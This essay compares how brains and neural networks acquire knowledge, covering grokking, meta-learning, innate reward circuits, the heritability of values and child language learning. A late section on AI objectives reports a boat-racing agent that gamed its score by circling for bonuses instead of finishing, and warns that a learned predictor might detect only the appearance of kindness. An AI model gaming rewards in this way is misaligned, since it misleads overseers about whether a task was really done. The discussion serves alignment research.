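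Several tests indicate that the network works this way. Its representations of the numbers have sizeable components for only 6 of the 56 possible circles, and the later stages make significant use of 5 of these. The network produces about 1.4 million scores across all pairs and all possible answers, and a formula with one weight for each of the five circles accounts for 95% of their variation. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 respond almost entirely to a single circle.

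The best evidence comes from removing parts of the scores. When the researchers removed any one of the five circles, the network's error rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five circles, the error fell by 70%. Both results would be unlikely if the formula merely happened to resemble the network's output.

Similar tests on earlier stages of training showed how the procedure arose. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, the circular method gradually developed, but accuracy on the unseen pairs hardly changed because the memorised answers still interfered. The network then lost the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps pulling every parameter towards zero, seems to drive this change. It favours the circular method because that method needs smaller parameters than a table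 of memorised answers. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks' accuracy on unseen pairs never jumped.

The network learned this procedure, including the circles, without anyone programming it in. The procedure is spread across more than 200,000 parameters, with dozens of units contributing to each circle. Weight decay is an inductive bias, but it is not tailored to addition, so the experiment is a clear case of a general learner acquiring a specific procedure.

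The result also complicates the direct fit thesis. The two agree in one respect, because every test pair combined numbers that appeared in training, and the network could not represent a 114th position. But Hasson and colleagues say that such networks don't learn simple rules that people can interpret, and this one did. They argue that when a network does seem to learn a rule, the rule is a by-product of structure in the training data. The rule here is such a by-product, but the network can't add without it.

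The same task doesn't always lead to the same procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks learned different mechanisms when the training settings changed. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in a very different network that generates images.

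### Learning how to learn

A general learner can also acquire new ways of learning. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. Each pair appeared several times before he replaced it with a new one. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. After hundreds of pairs, they guessed on the first trial and nearly always chose correctly from the second.

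*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation of how a general learning procedure could arise in the brain. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. Neuroscientists commonly think the brain does this with dopamine, a chemical that signals whether a reward was better or worse than expected and so guides changes in synapses. The prefrontal cortex is a recurrent network, meaning its neurons feed signals back to one another and its present activity depends on what happened earlier. Wang and colleagues found that when dopamine-like signals train a recurrent network on many related tasks, the network's activity comes to carry out a second, faster kind of reinforcement learning.

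Suppose a network plays many short games, each with two slot machines whose odds are new. A fixed preference for the left or right machine doesn't help the network win across games. Training therefore favours parameters that make the network's activity keep a running record of which machine has paid out in the current game. If researchers then freeze the parameters, the network will still find the better machine in a new game, because the parameters contain a learning procedure and the activity stores what the network has learned so far. Wang and colleagues' network also mastered a version of Harlow's task.

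Experiments in mice provide some direct evidence for this. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) blocked a process that changes synapses in part of the frontal cortex. Mice then failed to improve their strategy over many sessions of a task in which the better option kept switching. Mice that were already experts when the process was blocked could still adjust from one trial to the next. We would expect this if slow changes in synapses build a faster learning process that no longer depends on those changes.

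Language models also acquire a way of learning, called in-context learning. If someone gives a trained model a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, it will usually supply the French, although its parameters haven't changed. This ability relies partly on induction heads, components that find where the current word appeared earlier in the text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okonkwo", an induction head will make "Okonkwo" more likely after the next "Mrs". This works for any name, including one that never appeared in the training data.

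In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) cite findings that induction heads and in-context learning appear together, quite suddenly, during training. They also cite evidence that in-context learning develops when the training data contain many rare items and when items come in bursts, as a character's name does in a story.

These findings weaken the argument that fast learning requires an inherited procedure designed for it. An adult who picks up a new card game in minutes may be using a procedure that she learned through a slower, simpler one.

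### Order from chaotic activity

Feedback can make a recurrent network's activity chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. In 1988, Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers calculated that in large networks with random connections, activity dies away if the connections are weak but keeps fluctuating chaotically if they exceed a certain strength. A brain with roughly random initial wiring could end up in this chaotic state, and it is not obvious how it could then learn to produce anything as regular as the rhythm of walking.

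David Sussillo and Larry Abbott published one solution in 2009, a training method called FORCE. The network's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activity, and it feeds back into the network. Training changes only the weights in the sum. *full-FORCE* shows that the trained network behaves as if its connections were **J** + **uw**ᵀ, where **J** is the table of random connections, **u** the list of feedback strengths and **w** the list of output weights. In a network of 1,000 neurons that all connect to one another, **J** has a million entries, which stay fixed, and training sets only the 1,000 weights in **w**.

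The method works because it corrects the output weights so quickly that the output stays close to the target almost from the start. The network therefore receives nearly correct feedback throughout training, which suppresses the chaos. As the weights settle, the corrections shrink until the trainer can switch them off. In *Supervised learning in spiking neural networks with FORCE training*, a chaotic network learned to produce a wave with five cycles per second and kept producing it without further corrections, with slight errors in frequency and height.

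Moderate chaos is useful here because it provides many different activity patterns from which to build the output, but too much chaos prevents learning. *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks* reports that networks failed to learn when their random connections were too strong.

Brains probably don't learn the way FORCE does. According to *full-FORCE*, networks trained with FORCE need many more units than networks trained by gradient descent for tasks such as speech recognition, and their activity can be more complex than recordings from real brains. But FORCE shows that random wiring and chaotic activity don't prevent a network from learning an orderly skill.

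### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nanda and colleagues' network only did addition. Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, and they may do it in a much less orderly way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps.

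Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of one part of the model at a time with activity recorded during a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. For each arithmetic operation, about 200 units in each of 16 layers were enough for good performance. Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, for example, and others respond when the first number is even. Each unit makes certain answers slightly more likely, and the model produces an answer such as 158 because many units make it more likely at once. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and could assign 91% of the important units to at least one heuristic.

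Switching off all the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on problems that fitted its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off just 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero. That model's heuristics built up gradually during training, and no single general method replaced them at any stage the researchers examined, unlike in Nanda and colleagues' network, where the circular method replaced memorised answers.

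Other researchers have found something more like an algorithm in language models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites evidence that some models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a method like the one for clock arithmetic. *Close enough?* (2026) describes the same work, in which the models manipulate the helices for two numbers to produce the helix for their sum. This account is partly compatible with the one based on heuristics. A unit that responds to even numbers, or to numbers ending in 7, may be responding to a position on a circle, so the heuristics could be how a model uses a circular representation. Nikankin and colleagues similarly treat the circular features as one part of a larger mechanism.

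A model can represent numbers well without having learned a procedure for adding them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a small Llama model after further training on arithmetic. The last digit of each number was easy to read from the model's activity, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers when the representation was improved. A child who understands column addition can apply it to longer numbers, but this model failed outside its training range, as did the network trained on the sine wave.

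Seemingly minor design choices can affect which method a network learns. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a long number may be one token or several. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks trained only on addition form circular representations when numbers take up several tokens, because each token of the answer then requires a small modular sum. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representations vary. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that put several digits into one token, and warn that models that handle digits separately might do arithmetic differently.

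Even a general learner that acquires only a bag of heuristics does so without task-specific structure. These heuristics can also look like a module. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites evidence that switching off a model's arithmetic units ruins its arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities comparatively unaffected. This resembles the selective loss in face blindness, although nobody built a part for arithmetic into the model. The heuristics count only against the stronger claim that general learning reliably leads to general procedures.

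### Symbol-like mechanisms

Some psychologists think that the mind needs symbols, or placeholders that can stand for anything, and that ordinary neural networks can't learn them. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllable strings that shared one pattern, such as "ga ti ga". The infants then heard strings of new syllables and listened longer to those with a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe". Because the test syllables were new, the infants couldn't have relied on particular syllables, so Marcus argued that they had learned a rule about placeholders, ABA or ABB. He also argued that the simple networks of the time couldn't learn such a rule.

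Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such placeholders in Llama3-70B, a larger relative of Llama3-8B. They found a three-stage mechanism. Early layers replace each item with its role, A or B, according to how it relates to the other items. Middle layers predict which role should come next. Later layers then retrieve the item that currently fills that role. Nikankin and colleagues also found their heuristics in Llama3-70B, so the same network can use narrow rules for one task and something close to symbols for another.

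To find out what produces the symbol-like mechanism, Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch. Each problem gave one complete example, such as "cup tree tree", and the start of another, such as "lamp road". The network had to follow the ABB pattern and continue with "road". The actual items were arbitrary tokens.

Li and Webb tested for placeholders by editing the network's activity. They calculated the average difference in activity between ABA and ABB examples at the third token, where the two patterns diverge. They then added this difference to the activity for a new ABA problem, leaving the tokens unchanged. If the network represents the role separately from the token that fills it, its answer should switch to the one that ABB requires. The flip rate is the share of problems in which this happens.

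| What varied in the training data | Less diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Number of different tokens | 0% with 50 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Share of tokens that always filled the same role | Near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |

Networks with a low flip rate often still did well on new problems of the kind they had trained on. For example, when every token had a fixed role, a network could succeed by learning which tokens were As and which were Bs. With a small vocabulary, networks that relied on this shortcut failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles. Some low-diversity networks eventually developed placeholders, long after they first solved the task, which resembles grokking.

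The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seem suited to handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 90% or higher. They also tried a much simpler network without attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to pass information between positions in a text. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps to master the task. Networks can therefore learn this task without built-in features for handling symbols, although a suitable design speeds up learning.

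These small networks were trained on artificial problems and reproduced only the first stage of the mechanism in Llama3-70B. They applied the rule differently, by rotating the representations of the two tokens so that the correct one reaches the output. But the results suggest one reason why some networks learn narrow rules and others learn general ones. If a shortcut works throughout the training data, training need not produce a more general rule, and diverse data leave fewer such shortcuts. This may also help explain why language models use heuristics for arithmetic, since they can usually predict text well without getting every sum right.

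### From artificial networks to brains

In the experiments, artificial networks acquired versions of rules, symbols and new ways of learning through gradual adjustment. This answers the objection to the universal learner view that gradual adjustment can't produce these things, so evolution must have supplied them. But it shows only that brains might do the same. Natural selection could still have built in an ability that a network can learn, perhaps because inheriting it is faster or safer.

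Brains also learn under different conditions from these networks. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same few thousand sums more than 10,000 times. They used gradient descent, which adjusted every parameter at once, and weight decay, which favours simple solutions. Li and Webb trained some of their networks on 5 million different problems. It is unclear whether a brain applies any comparable pressure towards simple solutions, or whether its learning rule would find the same solutions. Hasson and colleagues themselves describe artificial networks as an extreme abstraction, since brains have many types of neuron, specialised structures such as the hippocampus, and a body that acts on the world.

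Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, note that some researchers praise artificial networks as the best current models of how the brain processes information, while others criticise them for what they fail to explain. Similar performance is weak evidence that a network and a brain use the same method, because even two artificial networks can solve the same sums differently. Experiments that interfere with the brain, such as the mouse study, are more informative. No comparable experiment has identified a circular method for addition or a set of placeholders in a human brain.

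In the experiments on addition and abstract patterns, researchers also decided what counted as an error. Nobody does this for a brain, so even a brain that learns all its procedures must inherit something that makes some outcomes better than others.

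## Built-in drives and rewards as a store of information

A brain's built-in drives and rewards could hold much of what it inherits. Several neuroscientists and AI researchers take an intermediate position based on this idea. Like Cannell, they think most of the brain is a general learner, but they expect that evolution put a lot of detailed, species-specific information into what that learner finds rewarding. A squirrel's cortex and a child's might then run much the same learning procedure, and the squirrel would learn to bury nuts and the child to talk because their brains reward different things.

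### Many objectives instead of one

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) gave an early version of this position in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*. A network that labels photographs usually learns by reducing a single cost function, a measure of error that applies to the whole network throughout training. They suggest that the brain also adjusts its synapses to reduce cost functions, but that it has many cost functions, which differ between areas and change as the animal grows up. They also think this learning takes place within specialised structures, such as those for short-term memory.

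A baby sees and hears a great deal but gets few labelled examples, and a general learning procedure that simply looks for patterns might learn useless ones. Marblestone and colleagues see no reason why such a procedure would learn what a person needs to know, in the right order. Having many inherited cost functions could guide it. For example, an area of the brain might first learn to detect faces with a rule as crude as two dots above a line. It could later learn to read expressions, using error signals from areas that deal with social reward.

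Adam Marblestone describes a more detailed example in an essay for Asterisk magazine. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a model of how infants could learn to recognise hands and follow another person's gaze. The model has an innate detector for events in which one moving thing makes another move. The mover is usually a hand, so these events give the infant examples of hands. Once the infant can recognise hands, it can learn which way eyes are pointing by assuming that people tend to look at what their hands are doing. This also requires an innate face detector to draw attention to the eyes, but the genome doesn't need to describe a hand or a gaze.

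Reputation isn't visible the way hands and eyes are, so it is harder to see how evolution could make people care about it. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he would feel ashamed if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's ideas badly. No gene can refer to LeCun or to podcasts, yet these learned concepts are somehow connected to an ancient feeling of shame. Marblestone thinks Byrnes has a good explanation of how this happens.

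### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Byrnes groups the brain regions he thinks learn from scratch into a Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, which holds innate reactions and drives. The Steering Subsystem can act on its own, as when a mouse runs from a bird. It also sends the rewards and other signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

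Experiments on rats provide some evidence that the Steering Subsystem can produce useful behaviour alone. In a discussion of his essay *The “short-term predictor”* (revised 2026), Byrnes cites a 1982 report that infant rats appeared to suckle normally after surgeons removed their cortex. A reader doubted that simple innate rules could explain how newborn opossums climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat after less than two weeks in the womb. Byrnes answered that following a smell and turning at random when blocked might be enough. His answer is plausible, but he offered no test of it.

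The Steering Subsystem needs its own sensory processing. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't specify which cortical neurons will respond to spiders, so it can't connect those neurons to a reaction in advance. It can instead connect the reaction to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from the eyes and has mostly innate wiring. But the superior colliculus detects only fairly crude things, such as sudden movement, threats and the rough pattern of a face.

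Innate detectors and reactions of this kind are task-specific, so this position does not treat the brain as a pure universal learner. Cannell also accepts some innate rewards and circuits, so he and Byrnes disagree mainly about how large and complex the innate part is.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

The main difficulty for this position is explaining how a crude detector can influence feelings about things it can't detect. Byrnes's explanation relies on circuits that learn to predict innate reactions.

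He introduces them with the example of a golfer who often gets hit in the face half a second after someone shouts "Fore!" and soon flinches at the shout. The predictor receives many signals from elsewhere in the brain, most of them irrelevant. In the simplest version, it strengthens its connections to whichever signals tend to arrive about 0.3 seconds before the blow. The blow is a much more informative signal than a reward because it indicates what the predictor's output should have been, while a reward indicates only how well things went.

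Marblestone explained to Patel how the same process could produce a fear of spiders:

1. Something small and dark moves quickly towards a person's body. The superior colliculus detects it and the person flinches, with no need for any concept of a spider.
2. The flinch counts as a bad outcome, so the person learns to avoid similar situations. This learning alone would not extend far beyond them.
3. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch. Whenever the person flinches, the cortical neurons that were active just beforehand gain influence over this predictor.
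4. The cortex has meanwhile learned a concept of spiders from sightings, pictures and conversation. The neurons that represent it are often active before these flinches, so they become some of the predictor's main inputs.
5. Someone says, "There's a spider on your back." The word activates the same neurons, the predictor responds, and the Steering Subsystem produces the reaction, although the superior colliculus has detected nothing.

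The predictor finds the concept of a spider by correlation, so the genome needs to supply only the detector, the reaction and a learning rule for the predictor. For the reaction to extend to the spoken word "spider", the sight of a spider and the word must activate some of the same neurons in the cortex.

People hear the word "spider" far more often than they meet one, so a predictor that learned from every mention should stop responding to the word. Byrnes proposes a possible solution in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (revised 2024). He adds a feedback loop that lets the circuit predict events further ahead, such as a meal in the next ten minutes. When the Steering Subsystem accepts a prediction for the time being, the prediction serves as its own correction signal, so there is no error and the synapses don't change. The predictor learns only when the Steering Subsystem overrides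 it, so a harmless conversation about spiders need not erase a fear of them.

Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and thinks the brain could have hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, and others predict reactions such as crying, goosebumps or running away. In one of his most developed examples, he proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus make an animal laugh when it detects slight signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in a play fight. A baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo. As the child's predictor learns from more abstract cases of mild threat, jokes and awkward moments can also trigger laughter.

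In Asterisk, Marblestone argues that songbirds and fruit flies have some of the mechanisms the theory needs. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memorised song than expected, and these signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. So the brain can compute a reward by comparing its own behaviour with something it has learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. This arrangement fits the idea that separate signals train separate predictors.

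Neither case shows that human shame or laughter develops as Byrnes describes. Marblestone himself says the theory is far from validated in its details and that the relevant brain mapping would take years. The spider case also has other possible explanations. A commenter on an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner describes research suggesting that people inherit a tendency to notice shapes like spiders and snakes, and learn to fear them more easily because they notice them more. That explanation would require even less inherited information.

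### What a set of reward rules would cost

Patel suggested that this position could explain how a small genome builds an intelligent brain. A reward function might take one line of computer code, he said, so a thousand would take little space. In a reply to Geoffrey Miller's essay *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes similarly guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines, compared with millions or billions for everything one adult likes and wants.

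A rule such as "If something small and dark moves quickly towards the body, flinch and send a penalty signal" takes just under 100 bytes as plain text. A thousand rules of 100 bytes each would take 100 kilobytes. Nobody has measured how many such rules a brain has or how much of the genome each one needs, so the table also shows the total if each rule takes much more space.

| Assumed size of each rule | Total for 1,000 rules | Share of the 49 megabytes under purifying selection | Share of Worden's 1.25 megabytes for a brain |
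|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 100 kilobytes | 0.2% | 8% |
| 1,000 bytes | 1 megabyte | 2% | 80% |
| 10,000 bytes | 10 megabytes | 20% | 800% |

The lowest figure is probably too low, because a line of code can be short only when it relies on other code. The rule about small dark things works only if the brain can already detect them and the right neurons can connect to each other. The compressed photograph network of Shuvaev and colleagues took about 60 kilobytes to describe. If each of a thousand rules needed its own detector of that size, the total would be 60 megabytes, which is more than the DNA under purifying selection could hold. The rules must therefore share detectors or use much simpler ones.

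Even so, this is a compact way to store knowledge. The rule for flinching stays the same size however much the person later learns about spiders, because the cortex and the predictor supply the rest.

### Cell types in the mouse brain

If evolution put most of its specific knowledge into the Steering Subsystem, that part of the brain should contain more varied innate machinery than the rest. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a preprint posted in February 2026, Chen and Macosko argue that it does.

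Their evidence comes from atlases of the whole mouse brain. To make one, researchers measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells and group cells with similar activity into types. The atlases show that the cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus mostly repeat a fairly small set of types, with modest local differences. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but many more distinct types, most of them rare. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially diverse, and one 2004 estimate put it at up to 1,000 types.

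Chen and Macosko compared the number of neurons in each region with the number of neuron types. Across the learning regions, the number of types rises much more slowly than the number of neurons, while across the steering regions it rises faster. They conclude that evolution enlarges a learning region by adding copies of the same circuit and a steering region by adding new circuits. They compare a steering region to tax software, which needs separate code for each special case. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order while the animal isn't breathing in.

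Marblestone thinks an innate reaction might need its own type of cell, because two neurons that connect without learning most likely do so through distinctive surface molecules. Other experiments link particular groups of cells to particular drives, and stimulating specific groups in these regions in rodents can produce thirst, itching or nausea.

The preprint is weaker support for Byrnes's theory than it may seem. It has not been peer reviewed, and its authors thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and helping with the writing, and Marblestone for helpful conversations. The atlases are separate work, but the preprint's interpretation does not independently confirm the theory.

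Counts of cell types also don't directly measure inherited information. Ten genes that can each be on or off could define 1,024 types, so many types may need few genes, and chemical gradients could give the cortex detailed inherited wiring without adding any types. Much of the diversity may also be unrelated to rewards, because the brainstem and hypothalamus also control breathing, body temperature and hormones. The thalamus is diverse too, although it is on neither of their lists. The atlases are good evidence that these deep regions contain many specialised innate circuits, but they don't show how many of those circuits train the cortex.

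### Whether the genome can specify values

Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that evolution can't have built most human values directly into the brain. For example, he says the genome can't specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and then produces fear, because each person learns the concept of death and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. He says the same of detecting when a person is thinking about cheating on a partner or notices that someone has higher status. The genome could specify an innate detector for cute faces, though, because it can connect a circuit to the retina, which is always in the same place.

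Turner rejects the idea that everyone's concepts end up in similar places in the cortex, where an innate circuit could find them. He argues that people born blind use their cortex so differently that such a circuit would miss its target, yet they still care about other people. But Ratan Murty and colleagues found that touching faces activates the usual face area in people born blind, which weakens this objection because it shows that at least some locations don't depend on sight. However, Byrnes points out that even if a concept is in the same place to within a millimetre, the individual neurons probably differ from person to person.

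Another reply is that evolution solved the problem with crude signals. In imprinting, an innate circuit responds to anything large, close and moving, which is nearly always the chick's mother, until other parts of the brain have learned what she looks like. As one would expect, a chick that sees a person at the wrong moment will follow the person. Turner accepts that imprinting works like this, but says it relies on things the chick can see. He can't think of a crude signal that would reliably indicate that someone is being cheated.

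Another critic argued that the body provides such signals. Animals had circuits that regulated hunger, fear and mating long before the cortex existed. The cortex has to predict the bodily effects of these circuits, so as it learns, its concept of a dangerous stranger becomes linked to fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts, which nobody in the exchange provided.

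Turner has become less certain. In 2022 his estimates of the chance that the genome has access to several such mental events ranged from 3% to 8%. He raised the figure to 30% in October 2024, after the invention of gradient routing, a method that confines what a neural network learns from particular data to a chosen part of the network. If genes can direct learning in a similar way, they could connect a reaction to the right brain region in advance.

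If the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, his argument is convincing against a ready-made circuit that recognises a learned concept. It is much less convincing against indirect influence, which could work through Byrnes's predictors, for example.

### What the heritability of values shows

In *The heritability of human values*, Miller (2022) objects that genes demonstrably affect values. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that genetic differences account for. Researchers often estimate it by checking whether identical twins are more alike than other twins. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. That average covers both physical and psychological traits, but he reports that political, religious and moral values are also moderately heritable. Growing up in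 the same family usually has much less effect.

Miller adds that the heritability of many psychological traits rises between childhood and adulthood. He thinks it should fall if genes only set up a few simple rewards and everything else comes from experience. He also says Turner's argument would wrongly rule out the evolution of the heart and spine, because the genome has no access to the finished organs either.

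Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope explained in his reply why the comparison with the heart doesn't apply. The argument is about how a fixed circuit could find something in the brain's learned model of the world, and a heart has no such model. Pope also said he would have guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a trait, including values, so Miller's figures don't contradict him.

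Byrnes finds the twin studies convincing and thinks innate rewards can explain them. Suppose a girl's drives would make authoritarian politics appeal to her, but she has never heard a case for it. Her views can't reflect those drives until she is older and has encountered more people and ideas. Heritability would then rise with age, because adults have had more time to find the beliefs and ways of living that suit their drives.

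Heritability is a poor guide to whether a trait is innate. If everyone inherited the same fear of heights, genes would explain none of the differences between people, and the heritability of that fear would be zero. Conversely, a trait can be heritable without any gene specifying it. Turner gives the example of mathematical skill, which is heritable although selection is unlikely to have built a circuit for mathematics. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn. The twin studies show that genes influence which values people end up with, but they can't show whether the influence comes through rewards, the senses, learning rules or ready-made concepts.

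### Designing an AI's objectives

If this position is right, a general learner like the cortex is only part of what makes a human mind. A developer who built one would also have to supply its objectives, which would determine much of what the system learned and pursued. Marblestone thinks machine learning researchers have neglected this. They prefer mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next piece of text, whereas evolution may have produced a long series of objectives that differ by brain area and age.

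Byrnes distinguishes drives that any brain-like AI would need from drives that humans just happen to have. The necessary drives probably include curiosity, at least early in training, and some attraction to useful material such as language. They don't include sympathy, guilt or a sense of fairness. He observes that some sociopaths are highly capable and understand ethics well, but don't care about it. He thinks an AI could be just as capable without caring about people, unless its designers worked out how human social drives operate and built in something similar. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* treats the design of the reward function as a central unsolved problem.

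Chen and Macosko suggest that AI systems are hard to align with human intentions partly because their objectives are too simple. Developers usually train a language model first and then adjust it with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's ratings which answers they prefer. Evolution, by contrast, gave animals many drives that limit one another. However, Chen and Macosko report no experiment in which a larger set of drives made an AI safer.

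Their own examples also show that having many drives does not guarantee behavior that serves their purpose. Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, so their arrival no longer matches the growth of plants that respond to warmer weather. People seek out sugar that harms them. An AI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to score more points by circling to collect bonuses than by finishing the race. In each case, behavior follows a signal that no longer serves its original purpose, and adding more signals creates more chances for this to happen.

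How much of this applies to current systems depends on how AI develops. Byrnes expects that language models will not lead to general intelligence and that developers will eventually build something more like a brain. Marblestone says that if language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a system much more intelligent than people.

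Learned predictors could help developers with goals that are hard to define. Nobody can write a rule that detects kindness, but a developer might find a crude signal that usually accompanies it and train a predictor on that signal. The danger, as with chicks, is that the predictor will learn to detect whatever best predicts the signal during training, which might be kindness or only the appearance of it. The developer would have to find out which before relying on the predictor.

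## What the data gap between children and machines shows

Children learn to talk from far less language than a language model needs. One explanation is that evolution gave them innate knowledge of grammar. Another is that they have drives and experiences that a program trained on text lacks. Although the gap is easy to estimate, it is hard to explain because children and models differ in much more than the number of words they receive.

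### The size of the gap

Children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by age three, according to the psychologist Michael Frank in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate of 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a total of 24 to 84 million by age 12, which it rounds up to 100 million.

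Developers count a model's training text in tokens, and an English word takes about 1.3 of them. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses this rate to convert the 300 billion training tokens of Pythia, a family of small research models, to 230 billion words. Chinchilla, a larger model from 2022, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 trillion words. Frank says that even open-source models now routinely train on trillions of words.

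| Training text | Words | Words for each one a child hears by age 4 | Words for each one a child hears by about age 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 230 billion | 12,000 | 2,300 |
| Chinchilla | 1.1 trillion | 57,000 | 11,000 |
| Each trillion words in a newer model | 1 trillion | 53,000 | 10,000 |

The last two columns assume 19 million words by age 4 and 100 million by age 13.

These ratios overstate how much text a network needs to learn grammar. Researchers often test grammar with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The smaller Pythia model that *Reading Without a Reader* examined gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports 78% for a small model trained on at most 100 million words, repeated ten times. Commercial developers also want their models to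 know subjects that four-year-olds don't, such as law, medicine and programming.

Word counts also leave out most of what a child receives. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that these counts can be misleading, because people hear words in a rich context while models get only the text.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children's grammar goes beyond what they could learn from the language around them. For example, English speakers turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question by moving "will" to the front, giving "Will the man who did read the book leave?"

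A child who has heard only simple pairs, such as "The man will leave" and "Will the man leave?", could conclude that the way to form a question is to move the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "will" or "did") to the front. That rule turns "The man who did read the book will leave" into the ungrammatical "Did the man who read the book will leave?" The correct rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so the child has to know how the words group into phrases.

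Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the argument formally. In plainer terms it runs:

1. Children reliably learn the correct rule.
2. What they hear also fits other rules. Sentences that would exclude the wrong ones are very rare, and adults don't tell children which sentences are ungrammatical.
3. A general learning procedure could not reliably choose the correct rule from this evidence.
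4. Children must therefore have innate biases specific to language.

The first premise is well supported for yes/no questions. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama found in 1987 that children aged four years and seven months or older consistently applied the correct rule. For the second premise, Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that the decisive sentences make up less than 0.1% of speech to children. But sentences this rare can still be numerous. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* gives an average of 4.5 words per sentence in a large collection of speech to children. At that length, 19 million words would contain about 4.2 million sentences, and 0.1% of those is about 4,000.

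Language models bear most directly on the third premise. If a network with no bias specific to language learns the rule from about as much language as a child hears, then a general procedure can learn it. The result would also weaken the second premise, because the text must have contained enough evidence, perhaps indirectly. But models aren't evidence of what children know, and a network's success wouldn't show that children learn the same way. Failure is also inconclusive, because a different general learner might succeed. A model trained on trillions of words is hardly relevant, since the argument concerns scarce evidence.

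Every learner has some inductive bias, including a neural network. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) cites work that traces part of a network's bias to its mathematical structure. Chomsky's opponents therefore need only a learner whose biases aren't specific to language.

### Grammar from child-sized input

An early test supported Chomsky's view. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) describes networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children, near the lower end of what a three-year-old has heard. The networks favoured questions based on word order over those based on sentence structure, an error children very rarely make.

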